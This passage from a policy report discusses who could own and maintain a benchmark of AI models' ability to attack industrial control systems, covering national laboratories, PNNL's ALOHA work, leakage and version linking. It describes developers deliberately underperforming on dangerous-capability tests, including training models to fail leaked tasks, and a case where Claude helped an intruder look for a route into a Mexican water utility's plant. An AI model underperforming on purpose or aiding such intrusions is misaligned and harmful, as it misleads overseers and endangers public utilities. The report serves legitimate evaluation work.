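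Google had harder tasks ready before its old ones ran out, and it could fund them itself. An academic group would often need another grant first, and universities tend to reward creating a new benchmark more than maintaining an old one. Academic tests are therefore more likely to be replaced by other groups' tests. For example, the American and British institutes used Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3. Replacing tests keeps the tasks fresh, but it breaks the series of scores that officials would need to see how quickly the danger is growing.

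Industrial benchmarks are harder to leave unattended. Keppler and colleagues plan to move some of CritBench onto real hardware. If they do, somebody will have to reset the devices, replace broken ones and keep track of how they are wired. Anyone can copy abandoned code and continue developing it, but outsiders can't use equipment locked in a laboratory.

### Consortia

An industry consortium can collect fees for as long as its members find it useful. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Meserole, testified that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. The Forum has the tax status of a trade association and a policy against lobbying.

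On cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum mainly publishes guidance about testing. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers start from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and then work out which steps of such an attack are hard enough that AI assistance would matter.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members largely agree on two dangers: a model could help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and it could carry out whole attacks alone. The Forum suggests five abilities to watch for.

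- Planning attacks
- Discovering unknown flaws
- Writing complex malware
- Gaining higher privileges inside a system
- Attacking a well-defended target without human help

All five would be useful in an attack on a power plant, but none concerns the plant's physical process. Of the members' published thresholds, only Microsoft's mentions critical infrastructure. One of Meta's describes an attack on a "corporate-scale environment".

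No member of the Forum is a power or water utility. Several members run large data centres, which need industrial equipment for power and cooling, so they probably employ some control engineers. But the Forum does not appear to have used that expertise in its cyber evaluation work.

The Forum is also the least independent of these owners, apart from the developers, because it consists entirely of companies whose models would be tested. It could still pay for a test. Google mentions a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The Forum co-funded and coordinated the trial, and an outside company, Panoplia Laboratories, ran it. An industrial test could work the same way if the organisation running it could publish without the members' approval.

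MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has more experience of running benchmarks. It is best known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies, universities, government bodies and individuals can join, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. Each benchmark has a working group that defines, develops and runs it. Members can help review benchmarks, and representatives with voting rights can chair working groups and vote in elections.

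MLCommons bases its membership fees on the size of the organisation and raised them in June 2025, but academics join free. Affiliates, a lower tier, can follow the open working groups only as silent participants (MLCommons, *Get Involved*). Most benchmark groups require membership, though outsiders can submit results to some benchmarks after signing a test agreement and a trademark licence. A water utility that joined could help write a benchmark if MLCommons set up a suitable group.

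MLPerf's consortium model might not transfer well to attack tests. Companies enter MLPerf because they want high scores, and their rivals have good reason to challenge an inflated one. On a test of dangerous skills, a high score could bring extra safeguards, a delayed release or bad publicity. A developer would be tempted to submit its AI model with poor tools and a small token budget. Its rivals might not object strongly, since they would have to take the same test.

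Keeping held-out tasks secret from developers is also difficult, because their engineers could sit on the working group that writes the tasks. MLCommons has dealt with this in AILuminate, its chatbot safety benchmark, which has public prompts for practice and private ones for official scores. An industry group would probably have to exclude developers from writing the private tasks. It would also have to decide who may release a score, and a developer with a vote on publishing its own bad result would have a conflict of interest.

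MLCommons appears to have no group for control systems. Its automotive working group has built a benchmark for one industry, but that benchmark covers machine learning in cars. Finding members who understand processes such as chlorine dosing would be a bigger change than adding another working group.

### How the private owners compare

| Owner | Independence from the companies tested | Equipment | Speed of change | Staying power |
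|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | None | Plenty of computing, but normally no plant | Fast | Depends on the company's priorities |
| Testing firm | Varies: Irregular works for developers, Booz Allen mainly for government | Device racks at Irregular, a factory testbed at Booz Allen | Fast | Depends on sales and on who owns the firm |
| University | Usually high | Mostly simulations | Quick to start, slow to renew | Code survives, but upkeep may stop |
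| Consortium | Low if developers control it | None evident for industrial tests | Probably slow, since members must agree | Good while members keep paying |

Testing firms look like the best private candidates to run an industrial benchmark, because they already have equipment and can change their tests quickly. Universities are better placed to write tasks that outsiders can inspect.

A testing firm's independence can change suddenly. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which later built DualChem with CAISSI. A contract for a shared industrial test should therefore let the sponsor move the work elsewhere if an AI developer buys a large stake in the testing firm.

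If six developers paid equal shares into a common fund, one that withdrew over a bad score would take away only about 17% of the money. That would protect the firm that owns the test from losing one developer, but not from all six withdrawing because they decided the test was too hard. Government money could cover that risk.

Whoever pays, the firm should regularly deposit a copy of the tasks, the harness and the wiring plans with a public body, so that someone else can rebuild the test if the firm closes or loses interest.

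## National laboratories: equipment, engineers and test environments

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. The government owns their sites and equipment, but contractors employ the staff at nearly all of them. In *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Tudor (2025) described their work as what private industry and academia "cannot, will not, or should not perform". Testing an AI model's ability to attack a waterworks probably fits that description, because AI developers don't have a waterworks and utilities can't risk theirs on a test.

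### Model plants and the people who run them

Two of the laboratories run CISA's ten model plants. According to CISA's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*, Idaho National Laboratory hosts a chemical plant, a gas compressor station, two electrical substations and a building management system. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Washington state, hosts a hydroelectric dam, a railway line, a seaport and two plants that treat drinking water and wastewater.

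Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource* describes control systems connected to scaled-down physical processes, so an attack can have physical effects. The main public tests of AI attackers cover electricity, water and manufacturing, and these small plants would add dams, railways, ports, chemicals and gas. CISA already lists evaluating operational technology products and running malware among the plants' uses, so testing an AI attacker would not change their purpose much.

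Idaho National Laboratory also has its own power grid for testing, which can handle up to 138 kilovolts (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). Many regional transmission lines run at that voltage, so engineers can see how full-size equipment responds to a bad command. The laboratory's security directorate, which Tudor leads, has nearly 900 staff and has worked on industrial control systems since the late 1990s. It supports the intelligence agencies and civilian departments. One of the laboratory's buildings has both secure offices and a controls laboratory, so staff with security clearances could probably write sensitive tasks close to the equipment.

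Idaho National Laboratory helps private power companies prepare for attacks through exercises such as Liberty Eclipse. It also leads CyTRICS, a programme in which several laboratories look for security flaws in energy equipment. People who do this work could judge whether a benchmark's tasks are realistic.

### Stormbreaker and its two methods

In July 2026 the Energy Department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California released Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI models in power systems and other OT. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed they launched in April. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Mjölnir is for testing attacks on the AI models that energy companies use. A utility might upload the model that helps it manage the grid to find out whether an attacker could make the model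 behave unsafely or leak confidential data. With Stormbreaker, users can also test how well an AI model carries out attacks itself.

According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), a model's success depends partly on its instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the target. Stormbreaker has two methods for studying these factors. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more components, keep the rest the same and measure the difference. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario harder until the model fails.

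The department announced no scores, so the figures below are invented. One model makes 20 attempts at each of four versions of an attack on a simulated substation. It uses general-purpose tools first, then tools built for industrial protocols.

| Scenario | Successes with general tools | Successes with industrial tools |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts with a connection to the right device | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
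| It must find the device on the plant network | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| It must first cross from the office network | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| It must cross while a defender responds to alarms | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Comparing the columns measures configuration transfer. Industrial tools double the success rate when the model has to find the device, but they make little difference once it has to cross from the office network, where the gap between 6 and 8 could easily be luck. A utility with these results might spend its money on the barrier between its networks, since good industrial tools are of little use to an attacker who can't get across.

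Reading down a column is limit discovery, and the limit depends on what counts as failure. With industrial tools, the model's limit is the second scenario if it must succeed at least half the time, but it hasn't reached its limit even in the fourth if a single success is enough.

Changing one component at a time can also mislead testers. In the example, testers who compared the tools only in the third scenario would conclude that tools hardly matter. To catch every such interaction, they would have to try every combination. With three options for each of five components, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, while changing one component at a time requires only 11 configurations. At 20 attempts each, the full set requires 4,860 attempts and the smaller set 220. If each attempt took an hour on a single physical plant running day and night, the full set would take over 200 days and the smaller set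 about nine. Testers would therefore do better to explore widely in simulation and use the physical plant only for a few configurations that matter.

### Whether a shared test needs fixed conditions

The Energy Department presents Stormbreaker as an alternative to judging AI by a single static threshold. It objects that traditional benchmarks give different models the same fixed challenges, so only the model changes. The score may be a poor guide to a working environment, where everything else changes too. In the invented example, a benchmark using the second scenario with general tools would give the model 45%, but a utility whose attackers had industrial tools would face a model that scores 90%.

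This is a good argument against relying on one number, but tests still need fixed conditions. The CritBench results showed that scores from tests with different tools can rank two models in the wrong order. The department accepts that static tests are useful for "apples-to-apples comparisons", and it promoted Mjölnir in April partly because users could compare models this way.

The owner of a shared benchmark could require every model to attempt all eight combinations in the table and publish the eight results instead of an average. Livermore and the utilities could vary everything else for their own purposes. Livermore would run the testbed, while another body, such as NIST, could own the small set of fixed conditions that made up the benchmark.

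Without such an agreement, Stormbreaker might make results harder to compare. The department has offered it to utilities, grid operators, equipment suppliers and other laboratories. If each chooses its own configuration, they will learn very little about how the models rank, even though they will learn a lot about their own systems.

### PNNL's work with Anthropic

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce cyberattacks on CISA's model water treatment plant, aiming to help defenders. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that a company that learns of an attack usually receives only a written description. To find out whether its defences would hold, the company has to rebuild the attack, which can take specialists weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

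PNNL's system, ALOHA, automates most of this. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) explains how it works. An analyst describes an attack in plain English, and Claude turns the description into a detailed sequence of steps. Caldera, a free program from MITRE, runs the steps on an isolated test network. ALOHA checks whether each step worked and adjusts the next one if it didn't. The analyst can then change the defences and run the attack again.

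Each party supplied something the others lacked. Anthropic provided the model, and CISA provided the plant. PNNL provided the engineers and the harness, and paid for the work from its own research funds. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* acknowledges that PNNL's test environment was more realistic than one an AI company would have had.

The best-known result is that ALOHA dealt with an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, but accounts differ on what it did in that time. PNNL describes defending against the attack, Anthropic describes reconstructing it, and SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes completing the attack sequences. Anthropic's version is probably the most accurate, because PNNL compares the three hours with the weeks that reconstruction normally takes. That comparison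 is PNNL's estimate, and the researchers don't appear to have timed a human team on the same attack.

In one run, the researchers' tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, and Claude found another way around it. This was resourceful for a 2025 model, but it shows skill with office computers. Neither Anthropic nor PNNL said how many of the roughly 100 steps involved controllers, or what happened to the water.

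The demonstration also wasn't meant to measure how dangerous Claude was. The model received a description of the attack, so the test didn't show whether it could have devised one. The announcements don't give the number of attempts or the success rate, which matters for a long attack. If each of 100 steps worked 99% of the time and the model couldn't retry, it would complete the whole sequence in only about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, that would rise to about 99%. ALOHA retries automatically, which is useful in a laboratory, but on a monitored network every failed step might set off an alarm.

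The three hours measure only how soon defenders could start testing, not whether they then blocked the attack. A criminal group with a similar system could presumably save as much time as defenders do. Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, told SIGNAL that someone working from the leaked playbook of the Conti ransomware gang had needed 20 to 30 days to build and check its techniques, and that ALOHA does this in about an hour.

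When Anthropic described the work, it no longer considered Sonnet 4 a frontier model, though PNNL was still demonstrating ALOHA with Sonnet 4 in February 2026 (IT Brew, 2026). Much stronger models are now available, and a new round of testing would be fairly cheap because the plant and the harness already exist. PNNL could turn the test into a benchmark by giving several developers' models the same objective, tools and number of attempts, withholding the attack description, and scoring the models by the state of the plant.

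### AI as the target or the defender

Most of the laboratories' other AI projects resemble Mjölnir more than Stormbreaker, because they test AI that helps run or protect infrastructure.

Idaho's TAIGR, which the laboratory described in August 2025, covers AI used in grid operations. A model that recommends which power stations to use might invent a plausible but harmful answer, or an attacker might feed it false data. Idaho plans to make the testing voluntary, as in CyTRICS, and to use a transparent method vetted by experts from utilities, laboratories and the government. It has discussed the design with the main trade and reliability bodies of the American power industry. An industrial benchmark could involve the same people, though equipment suppliers have a clearer reason to volunteer a product for TAIGR than AI developers have to volunteer a model for a test of how dangerous it is.

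Sandia National Laboratories leads four projects with money from the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. Three are about detecting, explaining or responding to attacks. The fourth, STAISYS, involves building emulated energy systems and attacking them to see how well the AI in them performs, according to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. Its researchers plan to run experiments at scale and estimate the uncertainty in the results, which would improve on industrial tests with eight or ten attempts. Sandia has experience with such emulation, and its paper *SCEPTRE* describes a system that models both the computers and the physical process.

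Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee set up its Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with the Air Force's research laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security among its partners (FORNL 2023). The centre looks for weaknesses in AI models and can use Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, to probe them in very large numbers. The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also mentions a cyber range on which its researchers evaluate AI-powered defences. Oak Ridge would be a good place to run thousands of simulated attacks, but tests on physical equipment such as pumps can only run as fast as the equipment does.

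Separately, NIST announced $20 million in December 2025 for two centres, one on manufacturing and one called the AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats. MITRE operates both with help from NIST's experts, industry and universities, according to MITRE (2025). The infrastructure centre's remit includes evaluating technology and dealing with adversaries' use of AI. Its first big project, which NIST described in August 2026, is a two-year effort to develop AI agents that detect and repair intrusions very quickly in systems such as power grids and water plants.

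The centre would need realistic attackers to find out whether those agents work, so it has a practical reason to want an industrial attack benchmark. MITRE could contribute Caldera and its catalogue of industrial attack techniques. But the centre's job is to get AI tools adopted, and it would be better placed as a contributor than as the owner, because an owner would be designing the test for its own products.

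### How a laboratory takes on a test

CISA's model seaport shows how a laboratory can get this kind of work. The Coast Guard's cyber protection team decided it needed better ways to train and test for attacks on ports, and CISA passed the request on. According to Ocean News' *Keeping Our Seaports Cyber-Secure*, the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security took up the project. PNNL runs the model seaport. The project combined CISA's programme, the research arm's budget and PNNL's engineers.

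Federal contracting rules limit the work a laboratory may accept. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) exists to meet a long-term research need that its sponsor can't meet as well in another way. It gets unusual access to sensitive government and company data, and in return it must be objective, avoid conflicts of interest and not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. The rule against competing could be a problem for an industrial benchmark, because Booz Allen already has a factory testbed and Irregular plans to test embedded systems. A laboratory would have to show that it offers something they don't. A 138-kilovolt grid would probably meet that requirement, but another simulated office network would not.

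The type of agreement affects who pays and who controls the results. The usual terms are below, though individual agreements can differ.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who normally controls the results |
|---|---|---|
| Order from another federal agency | The agency | The government |
| Cooperative research and development agreement | Both sides contribute, but the laboratory can't pay the company | Each side keeps what it brought; they can keep new results confidential for up to five years |
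| Work for others, which the Energy Department now calls strategic partnership projects | The outside customer, at full cost | Often the customer, if it is a private company |
| The laboratory's own research funds | The laboratory | The laboratory and the Energy Department |

An AI developer that hired a laboratory as an ordinary private customer to test its model might be able to keep a bad result to itself. An order from a federal agency is therefore the safest basis for a shared benchmark. The agreement should still specify who owns the tasks, the recordings of each attempt and the scores. An equipment supplier may also have a claim to some of the details, and a utility that contributed its network plans would want to know who could see them.

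Although PNNL paid for ALOHA itself, its researchers need permission to release the code. They told SIGNAL that they would love to make it open source, but the laboratory's commercialisation office must first go through a long process to establish that the software is safe to publish. Loc Truong, who leads the project, said that "sometimes you don't get permission at all". An owner that wants to publish a laboratory-built harness should get permission before relying on that harness.

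If NIST owned a benchmark that ran on the model water plant, it would involve three departments: Commerce for the tasks, Energy for the laboratory and Homeland Security for the plant. There is some precedent in the Department of Energy's *Collaborations to Advance Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024), a memorandum with NIST on AI safety research, and in another memorandum the two signed in August 2026 under the Genesis Mission. NIST's announcement of the newer one mentions biotechnology, quantum science and materials as areas of cooperation, so a water plant would need its own agreement.

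### Lapsed contracts and queues

Agreements between departments can lapse. In 2025 Livermore had to stop work on two CISA programmes when its contracts expired. One, according to Cybersecurity Dive, was a decade-old study of how failures spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. The other was CyberSentry, which uses sensors to look for intruders on infrastructure operators' networks. CyberScoop reports that the laboratory could not legally analyse the sensors' data without agency funding, and that the funding agreements were still going through the Department of Homeland Security. American Infrastructure's *CISA Cyber Threat Analysis Work Expires* adds that the laboratory needed an agreement between that department and the Energy Department before it could resume work.

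CISA responded that CyberSentry remained fully operational. Both accounts could be true if the sensors kept running while Livermore's analysts stopped looking at the data. A benchmark could stall in the same way if its test plant still worked but nobody was authorised to run tests on it. Developers wouldn't postpone their releases while two departments finished their paperwork, so the owner should have several years of funding and a second laboratory that can take over.

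Even with a contract in place, tests would have to wait for equipment. Suppose an attempt on the water plant takes one working day, including the time to reset the pumps and controllers. Ten models a year with 20 attempts each would need 200 of the roughly 250 working days. Testing each model both with and without industrial tools would need 400. The plants also have other users. CISA, for example, brought Louisiana State University and several energy companies to Idaho to practise responding to attacks. The owner would have to decide whether testing a new AI model takes priority over training a utility that booked months ago, when the training might do more for the security of the water supply.

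A second plant would shorten the queue, but it would also need engineers, spare parts and software licences. The $20 million that NIST gave MITRE has to cover two centres, and none of it is specifically for an attack benchmark. A cheaper option would be to test every model in simulation and send only the strongest to the physical plant. That would work as long as the simulation didn't screen out a dangerous model, so engineers would occasionally have to test one that had scored poorly on the plant as a check.

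### When a laboratory works with the company it tests

Partnerships with AI developers give the laboratories access to models and knowledge of how the models work, but they also give laboratory staff a reason not to upset the developers. Besides PNNL's work with Anthropic, Los Alamos National Laboratory has evaluated the safety of AI systems with OpenAI, and researchers at several laboratories have used OpenAI's models for years, according to Axios.

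In its announcement, PNNL describes the partnership as a way to rigorously test Anthropic's technology to prevent misuse. Anthropic's policy lead says in the same announcement that the work "feeds directly into our safety processes and how we build Claude". That is good for safety, and there is no sign that either side hid anything. But a laboratory that helps a developer improve a model is not the ideal judge of that model, especially if it also hopes to commercialise a product that runs on it.

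Other developers might also worry about fairness. Anthropic thanks the PNNL researchers for sharing data from the project. Such sharing is normal in joint research, but if one developer received similar records from a shared benchmark, it could learn how the plant works and which attacks succeed on it, and its next model might score higher for that reason alone.

It would help if a different laboratory ran the official test. PNNL could keep working with Anthropic while Idaho National Laboratory, for example, tested Claude with tasks that PNNL had never seen. The testing laboratory would have to disclose its own partnerships, and staff who worked with a developer could not help score that developer's models.

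This wouldn't remove the Energy Department's own conflict of interest, since it sponsors both laboratories and is also a partner of the AI industry. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* announced agreements for the Genesis Mission, in which Anthropic is one of the private collaborators. A department that depends on these companies for a flagship programme might not welcome a result that delayed one of their models. If another body owned the benchmark and had the right to release the scores, the laboratory could run the test without deciding whether to publish the result.

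## Keeping the tests current

Whoever owns a shared benchmark will have to keep updating it. Google's 2025 hacking tasks stopped challenging the company's best model within eight months, and an industrial set would run the same risk of becoming too easy. It would also take longer to update, because some new tasks would need equipment.

### Four ways a test ages

The most familiar problem is saturation, when a test becomes too easy to be informative. In February, a table in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave 55% as the best score on Cybench. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos had completed it. A test that is too hard is just as uninformative. In the same table, the best score on SeCodePLT, a test of generating attacks, was 0.2%.

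Tasks can also leak, and scores then rise without any gain in skill.

Attackers and equipment change too, and a test that ignores this can keep accurately measuring something that no longer matters. This happened to part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's yearly evaluation of search technology. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites the view of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its document collections fell behind those that search companies were using. Industrial tests would age unevenly. A controller may stay in service for fifteen years, so a task about one can stay relevant for a long time, but attackers can change their methods in weeks.

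Finally, harnesses improve. The CritBench results showed that better tools can greatly raise a model's score, so a score from an old harness understates what an attacker with newer tools could do. An owner could keep two harnesses, a frozen one for comparing models over time and a current one for estimating the danger.

| What has happened | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The best models have saturated the test | They bunch near the top | Add harder tasks |
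| Tasks have leaked | They no longer reflect skill alone | Replace the leaked tasks |
| Attackers or equipment have changed | They stay accurate but matter less | Write tasks about the new methods or equipment |
| Harnesses have improved | They understate the danger | Rerun the models with a current harness |

An owner has to know which problem a test has, because each problem needs its own remedy. For example, engineers using the Energy Department's Stormbreaker testbed can make a scenario harder until a model fails, but that doesn't help if attackers have moved on to something else. Saturation and leakage are especially easy to confuse, since both can appear as a sudden run of high scores.

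### How much a leak distorts a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a model can solve by skill, and c the share that has leaked. If the model always solves a leaked task, then

observed score = p + c(1 − p).

Leaked tasks raise a model's score by the share of tasks that it passes only because they leaked. If a model has a true pass rate of 30%, 20% of the test's tasks have leaked, and the model passes all the leaked tasks, its observed score is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.44, or 44%.

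The owner can reverse the calculation to find the true rate, p = (observed − c)/(1 − c), but only if it knows c, the share of tasks that have leaked. An observed rate of 44% could mean a true rate of 44% if no tasks leaked, 30% if a fifth leaked, or 20% if three tenths leaked.

Leaked tasks inflate the scores of weak models the most. If a fifth of the tasks leak, a model that can solve 5% appears to solve 24%, while one that can solve 90% appears to solve 92%. A leak can therefore push a fairly harmless model over a threshold while barely changing the score of a dangerous one.

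The assumption that models always solve leaked tasks is probably too strong for live attacks, in which a model can know the answer and still fumble a command. If s is the success rate on leaked tasks, the formula becomes

observed score = (1 − c)p + cs.

At s = 0.8, the model in the example scores 40% instead of 44%. If a developer wanted a low score and trained the model to fail the leaked tasks, s would be zero and the score would drop to 24%. The same leak could therefore make the model look much more dangerous than it is, or somewhat less dangerous, depending on how the developer used the tasks.

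The owner could look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on old and new tasks of similar difficulty. If a model scored 44% on 50 old tasks and 30% on 50 new ones, the 14-point gap could still be luck, because the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 points. Narrowing the margin to 14 points would take about 90 tasks in each group, and CritBench has only 81 in total. For an industrial test, records of who opened which files would probably expose a leak sooner than the scores would.

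### Linking one version to the next

Changing a test's contents can change the scores even when the systems being tested stay the same. One measure in NIST's face recognition test is how often software fails to match two photographs of the same person. In early 2019, NIST replaced its set of police mugshots with one that had fewer labelling mistakes. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) reports that the measured error rates fell substantially as a result. Anyone who compared reports from before and after the switch would have mistaken the effect of better data for an improvement in the software.

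Test designers deal with this by repeating some tasks in both versions. The usual tool is the Rasch model, which gives the probability P that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d))).

This is the formula given earlier for CAISSI's scale, in different units (one unit here equals about 174 points there).

Suppose every task in the old version has difficulty 0, and a model solves 60% of them. Its ability is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the new tasks have difficulty 1, the formula predicts a score of 1/(1 + exp(0.59)), or about 36%, which is 24 points lower even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

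The owner gives the old and new tasks to the same models to measure how much harder the new ones are, and can then convert later results to the old scale. For example, it might estimate that a newer model that solves 50% of the new tasks would have solved about 73% of the old ones. Without this conversion, an official who saw a score of 60% on the old tasks in spring and 50% on the new ones in autumn might conclude that models were getting worse at attacking substations.

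The formula also shows how little a saturated test can measure. GPT-5.1's 98.1% on CritBench's 21 live tasks implies an ability about 3.9 units above the tasks' difficulty. A model one unit stronger would score 99.3%, a gain of about a quarter of a task. The same improvement would add almost five tasks to the score of a model that started at 50%.

The link is more precise when more tasks are repeated. If one model solves 60% of 20 repeated tasks, the 95% margin of error on the estimate of its ability is about 0.9 units, nearly as much as the difference in difficulty in the example. With 60 repeated tasks, the margin is about 0.5 units. Testing several models on the repeated tasks also helps.

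TREC has done something similar for video search. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* describes a fixed set of "progress" queries that participants answered from 2022 to 2025 alongside new ones each year. Researchers have also compared results across years by running improved systems on an old test. Rowe and colleagues cite a study that did this with the original 1992 collection and found that most systems had become significantly better by 1997.

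Repeated tasks stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak. If a fifth of them leaked to the model used to link the old and new tests, its score on them would rise from 60% to 68%. The new tasks would then look about 0.35 units harder than they are, and the owner would overestimate the ability of every model tested on them.

The safest models for linking are therefore those whose training ended before the tasks were written. Developers can withdraw commercial models at any time, so the owner should include some open-weight models, which it can store and rerun for years.

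The Rasch model also assumes that hacking is a single ability and that each task has a single difficulty, and a new harness can make both assumptions false. CritBench's industrial tools greatly improved Qwen3.5's performance on live tasks but slightly lowered its score on recorded traffic. When the harness changes, the owner should therefore rerun the reference models on every type of task instead of adding a fixed number of points to old scores.

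### A break-in at a Mexican water utility

Real attacks can supply new tasks. In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered material from a hacking campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos helped them analyse one of the break-ins, at the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area.

The unknown intruder got into the utility's office network in January and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Nothing suggested that the intruder knew much about control systems or had set out to attack one. But when the intruder asked Claude to survey the office network, Claude found a server that connected the network to the plant's systems, identified why it mattered and looked for a way in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

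Dragos concluded that the AI models had contributed no new industrial attack skills but had made the plant easier to notice for someone already inside the office network. The evidence for this fairly modest finding is good, since Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts. Its claim that a person would have taken considerably longer to find the server is an expert judgment, without a timed comparison to support it. Dragos also recommends that utilities monitor their industrial networks, a service it sells.

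Governments have published little about the case. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged it on 7 May, but its entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), is a machine-written summary with a disclaimer that it does not represent official views. Governments seem to have issued no advisory since then about attackers using AI against control systems. An owner that wrote new tasks only in response to official advisories might therefore not have written any for this case yet.

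Public reports from companies come late. Gambit published its findings in April, about three months after the intruder entered the utility's network. CISA, which works with operators directly, might hear of the next case sooner and could pass on a description without naming the victim.

### From the break-in to a task

The owner should decide in advance which events will prompt work on new tasks. Reasonable triggers include a best score above 80%, evidence of a leak, a new edition of MITRE's catalogue and a credible report of an attack that the test doesn't cover. The owner should also review the tasks on a fixed date, even if none of these events has occurred.

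The Mexican case would qualify as an attack that existing tests miss. CritBench's live tasks begin with the model already connected to a device, and Booz Allen gave its models industrial objectives. Neither test shows whether a model would notice an industrial plant it had not been told about.

To test whether a model notices a route to a plant without being told to look for one, a task writer could invent a water utility with 40 office machines, one of which leads to the plant. The instructions would ask the model for a general survey of the network and the three most important machines, without mentioning water or control systems. The model would pass if it named the right machine and explained what that machine was connected to. The explanation matters because a model that picked three machines at random would include the right one 7.5% of the time. Some versions of the network would have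 no route to the plant, to catch models that always claim to have found one.

The task could stop there, without giving instructions for an attack or needing a physical plant. Dragos's account is public and later models will probably have been trained on it, so a task that copied the case too closely would be partly leaked from the start. The writer would also have to change the layout, the products and the names.

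Next, a water engineer and a security specialist who had not written the task would check it. They might find that a utility of that size would never have such a server, or that a second machine is an equally good answer. Gupta and Reddie argue that each benchmark should state what it is and is not meant to measure. The statement for this task would be that it tests whether a model recognises the route to a plant but provides no evidence of whether the model could get through. The reviewers could then check the scoring rules against that statement.

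The owner would then try the task on people. If several control engineers disagree about the right machine, the answer key is probably wrong. If office staff with no industrial training find the machine in five minutes, the task is too easy. The participants' times would also provide the human comparison missing from Dragos's account.

Running a new task on the stored reference models would show how difficult it is compared with older tasks. It can also expose faults. For example, if weak models regularly pass a task that strong ones fail, the scoring program may be rewarding a shortcut.

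An owner might want to use an AI model to mark the explanations. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) requires anyone who proposes automatic marking to explain how they will validate it, and does not accept agreement with past rankings as the only validation. This is sensible, because an automatic marker could rank last year's systems correctly and still misjudge a new kind of answer. Engineers could mark a sample of the explanations themselves and compare their marks with the model's.

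New tasks should enter the benchmark in batches on fixed dates, so that models submitted in the same month are tested on the same version. An owner with 80 tasks might replace 20 every six months. Each task would then serve for two years, and 60 would carry over each time so that scores can be compared across versions. A serious leak would justify an extra release.

Retired tasks would ideally become public, so that outsiders could look for mistakes and developers could practise on them. NIST's *About TREC* explains that researchers can use TREC's test collections and scoring software at any time. The invented office network could likewise be released as soon as it left the benchmark. A task based on a flaw in a real controller might have to stay private much longer, because plants could still be using that controller a decade later. The owner should decide when to publish such a task based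 on whether the equipment is still in service, regardless of the task's age.

### What NIST has learned from faces, fingerprints and search

NIST used to test face recognition software every few years. In 2017 it began testing continuously, according to SecureIDNews' *NIST launches ongoing face recognition test to evaluate accuracy* (2017). Developers can submit software at any time, and NIST publishes new results as they come in. By March 2020 it had issued 16 editions of its main report. The test was still running in autumn 2026, when Biometric Update covered an edition dated 1 September.

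Some rules from NIST's face recognition test would suit an industrial benchmark. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain that a developer may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how quickly it can tune its software to the test data. A developer can do this without seeing the tasks, by trying small changes and keeping those that improve the score. The software also may not contact any outside server. If NIST catches software trying to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes the reports.

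A four-month limit would be hard to apply to frontier models, since a developer may have a new one ready sooner and officials would want to test it. The owner could instead limit the feedback, for example by telling the developer which broad band its model fell into and withholding the results for individual tasks.

Face recognition developers also give NIST their software to run on its own computers, so NIST can test each developer's two most recent submissions as soon as new photographs arrive. An owner of AI tests would lack this advantage because frontier models usually stay on the developer's servers. An agreement to test a model should therefore include access to it for some time after its successor comes out.

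The change log in NIST's reports is worth copying too. Grother and colleagues record corrected photo labels, retired software and a bug that had made some programs look slower than they were. They keep the earlier editions available, so readers can see when a score changed because NIST changed something.

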